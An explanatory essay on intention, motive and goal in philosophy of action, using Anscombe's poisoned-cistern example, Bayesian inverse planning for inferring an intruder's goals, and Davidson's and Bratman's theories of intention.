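# Intention, motive and goal, and the assumption that malicious agents are rational

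## What "goal", "intention" and "motive" mean

People explain behaviour by goals, intentions and motives, and the differences between these matter most when the behaviour is harmful. A goal is a state of affairs that behaviour is directed at, even if nobody has decided on it. A person's intention is what they are settled on doing, or their purpose in doing it. A motive is the desire or emotion that explains why they pursue a goal. People use the three words interchangeably in ordinary speech, but criminal lawyers distinguish intent from motive. In *Lewis v. The Queen* (1979), Justice Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada described intent as the exercise of free will to use particular means "to produce a particular result", and motive as what precedes and induces that exercise of will.

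Philosophers and psychologists also use these distinctions, though they disagree about how to define each term. People who plan defences need them too. To protect a water supply against attack, planners have to make assumptions about what an attacker wants and how sensibly the attacker will pursue it. A common assumption is that malicious people are rational. Testing it requires clear definitions of "malicious" and "rational", which both depend on what "goal", "intention" and "motive" mean.

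### The man at the pump

Elizabeth Anscombe opposed the honorary degree that Oxford gave Harry Truman, the American president who ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she decided that his defenders had failed to understand the nature of his actions, and this led her to write *Intention* (1957). In that book she invented an example that philosophers of action still use.

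In the example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late to cure them. The people in the house are the leaders of a murderous state and their families. The poisoner has told the man at the pump about the poison and about the better government he expects to follow. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and his arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery.

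A man pumping poisoned water into a household's cistern is moving his arm, pumping, filling the cistern, poisoning the household and casting a shadow. Anscombe holds that these are descriptions of one action, and that he can act intentionally under some of them and not under others. Her test is whether the question "Why?", taken as a request for a reason, applies to the action under a given description. If he can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that", the question does not apply, and the action is not intentional under that description.

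When the question does get answers, they often form a chain. A man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people who drink from it. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the layers to Russian dolls, with each action inside a larger one. The man has to believe that each action serves the next. Someone who says he is going upstairs for a camera, knowing that it is in the basement, has not given an intelligible answer.

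Most of the remaining terms can be defined from this chain. An end is what a person wants for its own sake in a given action, and a means is what the person does to bring the end about. A side effect is a result that the person foresees but wants neither as an end nor as a means, as when the man notices the clicking and carries on. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) defines a desire as a psychological disposition that shows itself in purposive behaviour aimed at getting the thing desired. A reason, in the sense used to explain behaviour, is whatever makes the action make sense to the agent, whether or not it is a good reason. This is Singh's reading of Anscombe in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*.

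### Four men, the same movements

Some readers will want Anscombe's victims dead, which complicates the example, so this version puts an ordinary, wealthy family in the house. A passer-by would still see the same arm, pump and water, and eventually the same deaths, and only what the man knows and wants will vary.

Suppose he does not know the water is poisonous. His goal is his wage, he intends to fill the cistern, and his motive is a wish for money. He poisons the family, but not intentionally. Singh gives a milder example, in which a gardener sprays grass killer on a lawn, believing it is weedkiller. The gardener can say why he is spraying the lawn, but would be horrified to be asked why he is spraying it with grass killer.

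In one of Anscombe's variants, the man knows about the poison but does not care. He says that he wanted his pay and just did his usual job. He wants the same things as before. The deaths are a side effect, and on her criteria he poisons the family knowingly but not intentionally. Other philosophers use "intentionally" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the same man does poison the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. The dispute is about how far the word covers results that a person merely foresees, and neither answer excuses him. *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention* (Narboux, 2020) quotes her later remark that an arsonist who does not care whether there are people in the house is as much a murderer, if they burn, as one who aimed to kill them.

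By contrast, a nephew who needs the family dead so that he can inherit pumps in order to kill them. "Goal" is ambiguous here. *Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law* distinguishes between an immediate goal and a final one. The nephew's immediate goal is the deaths, and his final goal is the estate. If a solicitor told him that the estate was already his, he could stop pumping and lose nothing.

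The solicitor's news would make no difference to a man who hates the family. He also intends to kill them, but he wants them dead whether or not anything else comes of it.

| The man at the pump | Goal | Intention | Motive | What the deaths are to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know of the poison | His wage | To fill the cistern | Desire for money | An unforeseen result |
| Knows, and wants only his wage | His wage | To fill the cistern | Desire for money | A side effect |
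| Kills to inherit | The deaths, and through them the estate | To poison the family, so as to inherit | Desire for money | A means |
| Kills from hatred | The deaths | To poison the family | Hatred | An end |

The wage-earner and the nephew both act for money, but only the nephew intends anyone to die. The nephew and the man who hates both intend to kill, but for quite different motives. An observer can therefore know someone's motive without knowing the intention, or the intention without knowing the motive. Moral judgment does not simply follow intention either. Narboux cites two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot that closely match the wage-earner and the nephew. In one, a merchant knowingly sells poisonous food for profit, and in the other, an unemployed gravedigger kills to get business. Foot thought the merchant morally no better than the gravedigger.

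Hatred also shows why Anscombe calls motive a wider notion than intention. Some motives, like the nephew's, concern a future result, and to state one is to state a further intention. Others concern something that has already happened, which one cannot intend, as when the man at the pump takes revenge because the head of the family killed his father. A third kind, such as friendship, interprets the whole action without naming any event before or after it. Theories of motive differ on whether a motive is also a cause of the action, or a special kind of desire.

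### Goals without intentions, and intentions without further motives

Anscombe's original pumper hopes that killing the tyrants in the house will bring about a good life for everybody. He understands how pumping will poison them and how their deaths will change the government. On Millgram's reading, the pumper has no comparable understanding of how a change of government would produce a utopia, so his intentional action stops at the change of government. The utopia is still a goal in the sense that his efforts are directed towards it, but he is not intentionally bringing it about. Millgram would prefer to reserve the word "goal" for the intended action and to treat the utopia as what makes that action look worth doing.

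Conversely, on Singh's reading of Anscombe, a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason. Suppose a man doodling on an envelope is asked why and says "no particular reason". Anscombe thinks he has answered the question rather than rejected it, just as I answer when someone asks how much money I have in my pocket and I say "none". But Narboux shows that near the end of the book Anscombe classes some idle movements as voluntary rather than intentional, and commentators disagree about how to interpret this.

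"No particular reason" is an acceptable answer when someone is asked why he is doodling. If a man who had knowingly filled a family's cistern with poison gave that answer, we would not understand him, and we would suspect either that he was hiding something or that something had gone wrong with him.

### Three forms of intention

So far "intention" has been used in more than one sense. Anscombe begins her book by distinguishing three. On Sunday the nephew intends to work the pump on Monday, which is intention for the future. On Monday he pumps on purpose, which is intentional action. He pumps with the intention of killing his relatives, and this purpose is his intention in acting. If the police arrest him on Sunday night, he has the intention for the future but has not poisoned anyone.

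Anscombe resists the view that "intention" simply has three senses. As Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, the word is not like "bank", which happens to have unrelated meanings. The nephew's plan on Sunday, his pumping on Monday and his purpose in pumping are plainly related, and an account of intention should explain how.

Most philosophers now take the state of mind as basic and explain intentional action and further purposes from it, while some followers of Anscombe start from action in progress. Acting intentionally can't simply mean acting with a further purpose, because people can doodle without one, and even a long chain of purposes must end in something done for its own sake. Nor can it simply mean carrying out an earlier plan, because people wave to a friend across the street without having planned to. Explaining intention for the future in terms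 of action is no easier. Someone may intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and it is unclear what, if anything, that person is already doing.

An intention for the future also differs from a prediction, though the same words can express either. Speaks gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who has failed every other exam in the course may be predicting, while one who wants to annoy his parents may be stating a plan. The first would support the statement with evidence that he will fail, and the second with a reason that makes failing attractive. At the pump, both the wage-earner and the nephew could truthfully say that the family will be dead by spring, but if asked why, the wage-earner would talk about the poison and the nephew about the money.

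### "Malicious" and "rational"

In the broad sense, a malicious person intends harm to others, whether as an end or as a means. In the narrow sense, a malicious person wants the harm for its own sake. Merriam-Webster's *Malice* includes both senses. Its legal definition includes the intention or desire to cause harm by an unlawful act, and its definition for children specifies doing harm "for the satisfaction of doing it". The nephew is malicious only in the broad sense, the man who hates the family is malicious in both, and the wage-earner is malicious in neither. Some legal usage is looser still. The court in *Gee v. Culver* (1886), following an older English case, contrasted the popular meaning, ill will, with the legal one, "a wrongful act done intentionally without just cause or excuse". The wage-earner might well be malicious by that standard, even though he bears no ill will.

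The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer reserved the word "malicious" for people who want others to suffer as an end in itself. Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, illustrates this view with the film *Reservoir Dogs*. Two robbers, Mr. White and Mr. Pink, will shoot anyone who stands between them and the exit but take no pleasure in it. Their colleague Mr. Blonde tortures a captured policeman and tells him that he is doing it for amusement, not information. Schopenhauer would call only Mr. Blonde malicious and the other two egoists, because they treat other people's pain merely as a means.

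Hatred can occur without malice in the narrow sense, though the table above makes the two easy to equate. *Epistemic Malevolence* (Baehr, 2010) describes a soldier who comes to oppose the enemy deeply and personally out of love for his country, but who would have nothing against these people if there were no war. Baehr is willing to call him malevolent, although his hostility serves a further end. Robert Adams, whom Baehr is answering, reserves malice for opposition that serves no further end. The soldier is not malicious in the narrow sense defined here unless he has also come to want the harm for itself.

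A malicious agent is rational if it chooses means suited to its ends, whatever those ends are. A man who hates the family and wants to kill them is rational in this sense if he picks a poison that nobody will notice in time, but not if he tries to kill them by pumping them water from a well he knows to be clean.

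## Goals and how observers infer them

Whether a person's means are suitable depends on his ends, which other people usually have to infer from the means he chooses. Suppose a man pumps clean water into the house of a family he hates. A neighbour who sees this could conclude that he is trying to poison the family but is very bad at it, or that he isn't trying to poison anyone. To decide, the neighbour needs some idea of what it is for behaviour to have a goal, and of how sensibly people pursue their goals.

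### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event.

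Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a torpedo that seeks its target. It receives signals from the target and steers according to the size of its error, which reduces the error. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. They also describe how feedback can go wrong in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand overshoots, corrects too far the other way and swings more and more widely until the water spills. He still has the goal of drinking, even though he doesn't reach it.

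Explanations by purpose had a poor reputation at the time, largely because they seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. In the feedback account, the cause is the present error rather than a future event.

The account also separates a thing's goal from its function. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't work towards any final condition. A gun also has a function, but any goal belongs to the person firing it. The two can conflict in one object. If a torpedo locks on to the submarine that fired it, that submarine becomes its goal, although its function is to sink enemy ships.

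If a goal is only a state of affairs that behaviour is directed at, a thermostat has one, because it compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. Some people find that absurd, since a thermostat doesn't want anything, but a defender of this account can accept it because the definition doesn't require wanting.

Goals that are absent or impossible are harder to explain. A man may dig up a garden for treasure that isn't there. He can't receive signals from the treasure, and his digging can't bring him closer to it. Other people have spent years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. A defender of the feedback account could reply that the signals need only come from the world, and that the agent compares them with a standard it already has, as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting. Rosenblueth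 and colleagues allow for this when they describe the error as the difference between an object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". But the explanation then depends mostly on the standard, and the digger's standard seems to be a representation of treasure.

### Goals that an agent represents

If a goal is an end that the agent represents, then someone can pursue a thing that does not exist, but it is hard to say what counts as representing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that one could disconnect a thermostat's control mechanism from the boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about the mechanism makes its states concern temperature. In *True Believers* (1981), he then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest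 reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room it heats. On this view, a thermostat and a person differ in degree.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for a sharper test. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. Bennett doubts that any single chemical or physiological explanation covers all these episodes and nothing else. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so mentioning what it wants adds nothing to the explanation. Researchers who try to measure goal-directedness in AI systems face a similar choice between studying what a system does and how it works.

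An agent that can represent one thing as leading to another can have instrumental goals, like the nephew's goal of killing his relatives, as well as final ones. Observers usually find instrumental goals easier to identify, because agents with very different final goals can have the same instrumental goal. Someone who steals an office key may want money, revenge or a look at his own personnel file.

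Dennett proposes rules for inferring an agent's final goals. An observer first attributes the desires that the agent ought to have, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is the best way to satisfy them. When a person gives a basic desire as his reason, people normally stop asking "Why?". Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation. An observer who follows these rules will be slow to conclude that someone wants harm for its own sake, and will first look for a reason such as money or fear.

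### Working backwards from what someone does

People seem to assume from early in life that agents pursue their goals efficiently. Experiments suggest that infants between six and twelve months old expect even moving shapes on a screen to take an efficient route to a goal. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), it has long been proposed that people understand each other by assuming, more generally, that agents seek rewards and avoid costs given what they believe.

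Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turn the assumption into a calculation. Planning runs from a goal to actions, and an observer runs it in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the actions, and P(actions | goal) is the probability of the actions if the agent has that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal and scales the results so they add up to 1.

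To find P(actions | goal), the observer needs a theory of how people with a given goal behave. Nobody always takes the best route, so Baker and colleagues assume that choice is noisily rational. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of λ times the option's utility, meaning its value to the agent:

P(option) = e^(λ × utility of the option) ÷ the sum of e^(λ × utility) over all the options

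The agent chooses at random when λ is 0 and picks the best option more reliably as λ rises. Baker and colleagues write β for λ. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility replaces utility.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by showing short animations to sixteen participants. A small circle, described as an intelligent alien, moved through a maze containing three possible goals, A, B and C. When the animation paused, participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a gap in the wall led straight towards B. If the alien went round the wall anyway, participants thought B less likely than when there was no gap, apparently because an alien heading for B would have taken the short cut.

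The ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a model in which the alien occasionally changes its goal, and 0.82 with a model in which each alien has one fixed goal. The fixed-goal model could account for detours only as noise, so it fit best with a λ of 0.5, whereas the changing-goal model fit best with a λ of 2. An observer can therefore take the same detour as evidence of carelessness or of a change of mind, depending on which goals the observer considers.

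In a second experiment, another sixteen people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind earlier. This time the best value of λ for the changing-goal model was only 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed noisier aliens because the instructions mentioned that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

The study is about how people infer goals and does not show that they infer them correctly. Not all the results favour elaborate reasoning. A crude rule based only on the alien's latest movement reached 0.96 in the first experiment, and the difference came from a small set of ambiguous paths. The mazes also left out false beliefs, since the models assumed the alien knew the whole layout.

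Some goals concern what another agent is trying to do. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to several agents, so that an observer could infer whether one was helping another up a hill or getting in its way. An observer has to infer both the victim's goal and the hinderer's to recognise that someone is hindering.

### An intruder passes the cash box

An intruder breaks into an office building at night, walks past an unlocked cash box and goes to the archive. Based on past break-ins, the security manager thinks an intruder has a 90% chance of being a thief and a 10% chance of being a saboteur who wants to destroy records. Suppose a thief values the cash box at 3 and the archive at 0, and a saboteur values the archive at 3 and the cash box at 0.

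With λ = 1, a saboteur goes to the archive with probability e³ ÷ (e³ + e⁰), which is 20.1 ÷ 21.1, or about 95%. A thief goes there about 5% of the time. A saboteur is therefore about twenty times as likely as a thief to visit the archive. The odds of sabotage were 1 to 9 before the visit and are now 20.1 to 9, which is a probability of about 69%.

With λ = 0.2, the relevant number is e^0.6, or about 1.8. Thieves now wander into the archive fairly often, so the manager learns much less from the visit. The odds of sabotage are 1.8 to 9, or a probability of about 17%.

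| λ | Chance that a thief goes to the archive | Chance that a saboteur does | Probability of sabotage after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 65% | 17% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 98% |

The manager sees the same thing in every row, and only the assumption about the intruder's rationality changes. The result also depends on the prior. A manager who assumed a λ of 1 but thought that only one intruder in a hundred was a saboteur would arrive at about 17% too, so two people could agree on that figure while disagreeing about how rational intruders are and how many of them are saboteurs.

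More observations help if the rule is right. Even with λ = 0.2, an intruder who made four independent choices to pass such a box and go on towards the archive would probably be a saboteur (about 55%). But real mistakes are often systematic. A thief who believes that unlocked cash boxes are bait will pass every one of them, and the manager will become more and more confident of the wrong answer. Or the thief may want something from the archive, such as the combination of a safe, in which case the archive is an instrumental goal and the manager needed a third hypothesis. Planners also use the rule to predict which target an attacker will choose, and the same errors can have serious consequences there. The rule also leaves out the biases of people who judge real wrongdoers.

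### Charity and the intentional stance

An observer cannot measure the intruder's rationality before inferring his goal, because counting how often the intruder chooses badly requires knowing what he was trying to get.

The philosopher Donald Davidson found a similar circle in language. In Rawling's illustration, a person is stranded on a desert island with someone whose language is completely unknown to him. He needs to know what she believes to learn what her sentences mean, but he also needs to know what her sentences mean to learn what she believes. Choice has the same structure, since Davidson describes it as the product of how much we value the possible consequences and how strongly we believe that they will follow. *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* adds that belief, desire and meaning cannot be analysed in terms of one another.

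Davidson gets into the circle through the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and, in simple cases, true as the interpreter sees it. If she says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word probably has something to do with rabbits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he does not regard the speaker's rationality as a hypothesis that evidence might refute, because if her behaviour showed too little consistency, there would be no thoughts or meanings to interpret.

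Davidson still allows for irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he divides the mind into loosely separate parts, so that a desire in one can cause a belief in another without being a reason for it. Some philosophers reject his wider project. Rawling, for example, agrees with critics who think nobody could interpret a speaker from scratch.

Dennett uses the assumption that agents are rational to predict what they will do. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, or by assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do, but neither method is usually practical with people. The observer instead takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which he first described in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The observer treats the agent as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its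 situation, and predicts that it will act on them. For example, someone who overhears a woman on the telephone say that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and ask him to pick up some wine, can predict that the husband and his boss will soon arrive with a bottle, whereas a physicist would need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing.

For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be an agent whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively. One objection is that the method works on anything, even a lectern, if we say that it wants above all to stay where it is. Dennett replies that we learn nothing from this, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to match.

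Dennett's method starts by assuming perfect rationality, and the observer then "revises downward as circumstances dictate". The hard part for a security manager is deciding how far to revise, and Dennett deliberately sets aside the hard cases of irrationality. He accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good, but he thinks the possibility of radically different ones is negligible in practice. That is plausible when the observer has lived next door to the person for thirty years, but much less so when the observer has only one night's camera footage of a stranger.

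The principle of charity rules out interpreting the intruder as someone who never acts for a reason. But the manager can't use it to determine whether λ is 0.2 or 1, because an intruder with either value would be rational enough to interpret.

### A proof that behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of footage would settle the matter for the manager. They were studying computers that learn what people want by watching them, and their result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

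One way to model a person is as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour, π, and wants to find the p and R that produced it, so that p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, so every reward function fits the evidence. A helper who tried to serve the person on this evidence alone could not rule out a large loss either. Whatever the helper did, some possible reward function would make the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

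Some ambiguities of this sort are harmless. The choice rule multiplies λ by utility, so a thief who values the cash at 3 and has a λ of 0.2 behaves exactly like one who values it at 0.6 and has a λ of 1. No amount of observation would distinguish the eager, careless thief from the half-hearted, careful one, but both want the cash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the indeterminacy that Davidson accepted to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the pattern is the same. But if λ is −1, the agent tends to choose what he values less. A thief with this λ goes to the archive 95% of the time, exactly like a saboteur with a λ of 1, so an observer could attribute opposite desires to the agent on the same evidence.

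Most people would dismiss the perverse thief as a needlessly complicated idea. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simple explanations would exclude such cases. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any correct explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

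- The intruder wants nothing, and simply does what he does.
- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing, and he succeeds perfectly.
- At every moment he wants to avoid exactly what he is doing, and he fails perfectly.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out an explanation's opposite either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

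The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one in which a few basic operations are short to write, because in a contrived language any explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that human biases are full of arbitrary detail. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include facts like these. Even if this argument failed, simplicity would still not distinguish an explanation from its mirror image.

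### What else an observer can use

People routinely judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Dennett's list of basic desires would be one such assumption, and so would the claim that people do not systematically aim at what they hate, which rules out the perverse thief. Davidson would also rule out the thief on grounds other than observed behaviour, but he might object to calling this an assumption, since he holds that a creature that always acted against its own desires would have no desires at all.

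An observer can also model particular mistakes instead of general noise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. The manager could do the same by including a hypothesis about thieves who suspect a trap. This works only for biases the observer has thought to include.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help reveal their goal when the decision alone does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she expected to win and so wanted the money, but if she estimated them from Bob's manner, she expected to lose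 and so wanted him to have it. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which, provided they understood what each step referred to. Similarly, if the police found notes in which the intruder had described the cash box as bait, his walking past it would no longer be much evidence of sabotage.

An observer can instead ask a person what he wants. Dennett calls a person's unforced word the very best evidence of what he desires, and without language it would be hard to attribute a wish for anything as specific as a two-egg mushroom omelette. Speech can also make desires look more precise than they are, as when a waiter asks a customer who has ordered baked beans how many he would like. Speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. An intruder who says that he only came for the money may be telling the truth, or he may have worked out that the penalty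 for theft is lower. A manager who discounts the statement for that reason assumes that the intruder chooses his words rationally.

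## Intention as a commitment to act

An observer who infers an intruder's goal from his route through a building has to consider what the intruder might want, what he believes and how reliably he chooses. This inference leaves out his intentions. Davidson's view in the 1960s was roughly that an intention is just a desire and a belief combined, in which case the omission would not matter. Many philosophers now think that an intention also commits a person to acting, in a way that desires and beliefs do not, but they disagree about what the commitment consists of.

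On Sunday night, the nephew who plans to poison his relatives for their estate has not yet touched the pump. He may wish them dead and know that poison would kill them, but the same is presumably true of some heirs who would never act on that wish. A theory of intention should explain what the nephew has that they lack.

### Davidson's two theories

In 1963 Davidson argued that to act with an intention is to act for a reason, and that a reason consists of two mental states, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. In one of his later examples, a cook adds sage to a stew with the intention of improving the taste. She wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson took the phrase "the intention with which she acted" to redescribe her action in terms of her reason,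 not to name a further state or event.

Davidson required the desire and the belief to cause the action, because a person can have both without acting on them. The cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would help, but add the sage only because she mistook it for parsley.

Davidson came to see that this theory could not cover intentions that nobody has yet acted on, such as the intention to review a book one has not opened, because there is no action to redescribe. He also could not treat these cases as a separate phenomenon. A person who is writing the word "action" and has written only the "a" intends to write the "c", and her attitude to the "c" seems the same as it was before she started. Almost every action takes time, so the same state must be present while people act, and the theory had left it out.

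By 1978 Davidson had concluded that this state is a judgement. A man who wants something sweet judges that eating a particular sweet would be desirable in so far as it is sweet. If he learns that it is poisonous, he also judges that eating it would be undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. These judgements are consistent because each concerns only one aspect of the action. Davidson thought that desires correspond to these limited judgements, and that an intention is an unconditional, or "all-out", judgement that an action is desirable, given everything the agent believes about the future. A man may want to go to London next week without intending to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. Nobody can intend what he believes to be impossible. On this theory, the nephew differs from other heirs because he has concluded that poisoning the family is desirable, and not merely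 that it would pay his debts.

Michael Bratman objected that people can choose between options when they know that neither is better. Suppose the nephew has two equally effective poisons. He picks one, and now he intends to use it. If intending to use a poison means making an all-out judgement that it is better than every alternative, he has no such intention. If it means judging only that the poison is no worse than the alternatives, he intends to use each poison, although he knows that he will use only one. Eugene Chislenko has defended the stricter version, which requires the option to be judged better. He suggests that a person facing a tie can drift, without intending anything, until one option stands out, like a donkey that finds itself slightly closer to one of two identical bales of hay. But some options, such as two very different careers, are not equal even though neither is better,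 and a small improvement to one does not settle the choice.

Weakness of will is a bigger problem for the view that intending to do something means judging it best. A smoker concludes that he ought to quit, and decides to go on smoking. Davidson replied that the smoker's conclusion that quitting is better all things considered is still conditional on the things he has considered. He can therefore judge without qualification that smoking is better, and this second judgement is his intention. The reply has convinced few philosophers. It seems possible for someone to understand that the option supported by better reasons is the better one, see that quitting is that option, and still light another cigarette. A defender could still equate intention with some weaker favourable judgement, provided that people always see some good in what they do, which is disputed. But both the smoker and the man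 with two poisons seem to have decided what to do without judging it best.

### Intentions as plans

For Bratman, the essential feature of intention is being settled on what to do. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) begins with intentions for the future and describes people as planning creatures. They decide in advance because they can't always think clearly when the moment comes, because some projects take a long time, and because other people need to know what to expect of them. Planning helps people pursue almost any goal, good or bad.

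Suppose the nephew decides on Friday to carry out the poisoning on Monday. He stops weighing whether to do it and starts to think about how. He has to buy the poison and find out when the caretaker goes home. He turns down a friend's invitation to the seaside on Monday. His plan is still partial, and he will fill in the details as he learns more. An heir who merely wishes the family dead does none of this, however strong the wish. Unlike a desire, which competes with other desires to influence what a person does, an intention controls what he does unless he reconsiders it, and he tends not to reconsider it without a new reason.

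Intentions also have to fit together. Bratman calls a person's intentions strongly consistent, relative to his beliefs, if he could combine them all into one plan and carry out the whole plan in a world where those beliefs were true. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. A man can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today, even if he knows he has time for only one, but he is reasoning badly if he intends to do both.

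Similarly, someone who intends an end, and believes he will reach it only if he intends a certain means, should intend the means or give up the end. The belief must be about intending the means, because people need not intend everything their plans require. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) repeats John Broome's example of a man who must wake at six to catch a flight to Venice. His neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning, so he doesn't need to intend to wake up.

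Bratman defends these demands by arguing that people who meet them get more of what they want in the long run. The demands do not give the planner extra reasons to act. If deciding to poison the family gave the nephew a new reason to poison them, that reason could be enough to turn a foolish decision into a sensible one. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

It is hard to explain why someone should stick to a plan when dropping it would be better. If the general usefulness of planning gives him a reason to stick to it this time, the bootstrapping problem returns. If it doesn't, planning is a useful habit that sometimes makes him reason badly. Bratman later answered that the demand rules out only a combination of attitudes: intending the end, believing that the means is necessary, and not intending the means. The nephew can avoid this combination either by buying the poison or by abandoning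 the murder. Bratman also came to value consistency as part of governing oneself, and not only for its results. Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, call the supposed demands a myth and think that there are only reasons for and against particular actions. The dispute continues, and it also matters morally, because a person who resists reconsidering his plans may fail to notice new moral reasons against them.

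### Two targets and one prize

Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. He uses a video game example, which he builds up in three stages.

A player tries to guide a missile into a target in a difficult game. He doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill, in just the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally. Next, since he is ambidextrous, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally. Finally, the machines are linked, and he knows that both will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once, so he can hit either but not both. Hitting either one wins a prize. He decides that playing both games gives him the best chance of a prize, and he again hits target 1.

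Bratman's argument then runs as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard, and in the same way, to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that as well.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so these two intentions were inconsistent with his beliefs, and he was irrational to have them.
5. But he was not irrational, because playing both games was a sensible way to win the prize.

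Since the first four steps together contradict the fifth, Bratman rejects the Simple View. A defender might reply that the player intentionally hit one or the other of the targets, not target 1 in particular. Bratman accepts this description for someone who fires a single gun at a pair of targets, hoping to hit one or the other. But the player steers each missile separately by watching that missile's target, and he stops trying to hit target 1 when he sees that he has hit it. A defender might also say that the prize justifies having inconsistent intentions. Bratman answers that to win the prize the player needs only to try to hit each target, and he can intend to try without intending to hit each one.

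Bratman concludes that someone who acts intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily the thing he does intentionally. For example, a skilled basketball player can intend to take a jump shot without planning his footwork. If he recently injured his left foot and notices as he shoots that he is landing on it, Bratman would say he lands on it intentionally, although he intended only to take the shot.

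The distinction between doing something intentionally and intending to do it could affect how we describe an attack. A saboteur might attack the controls of two power stations at once, knowing that as soon as one fails, the operator will disconnect the other and put it out of the saboteur's reach. If he disables one station, then on Bratman's account he did so intentionally, but he may have intended only to try to disable it.

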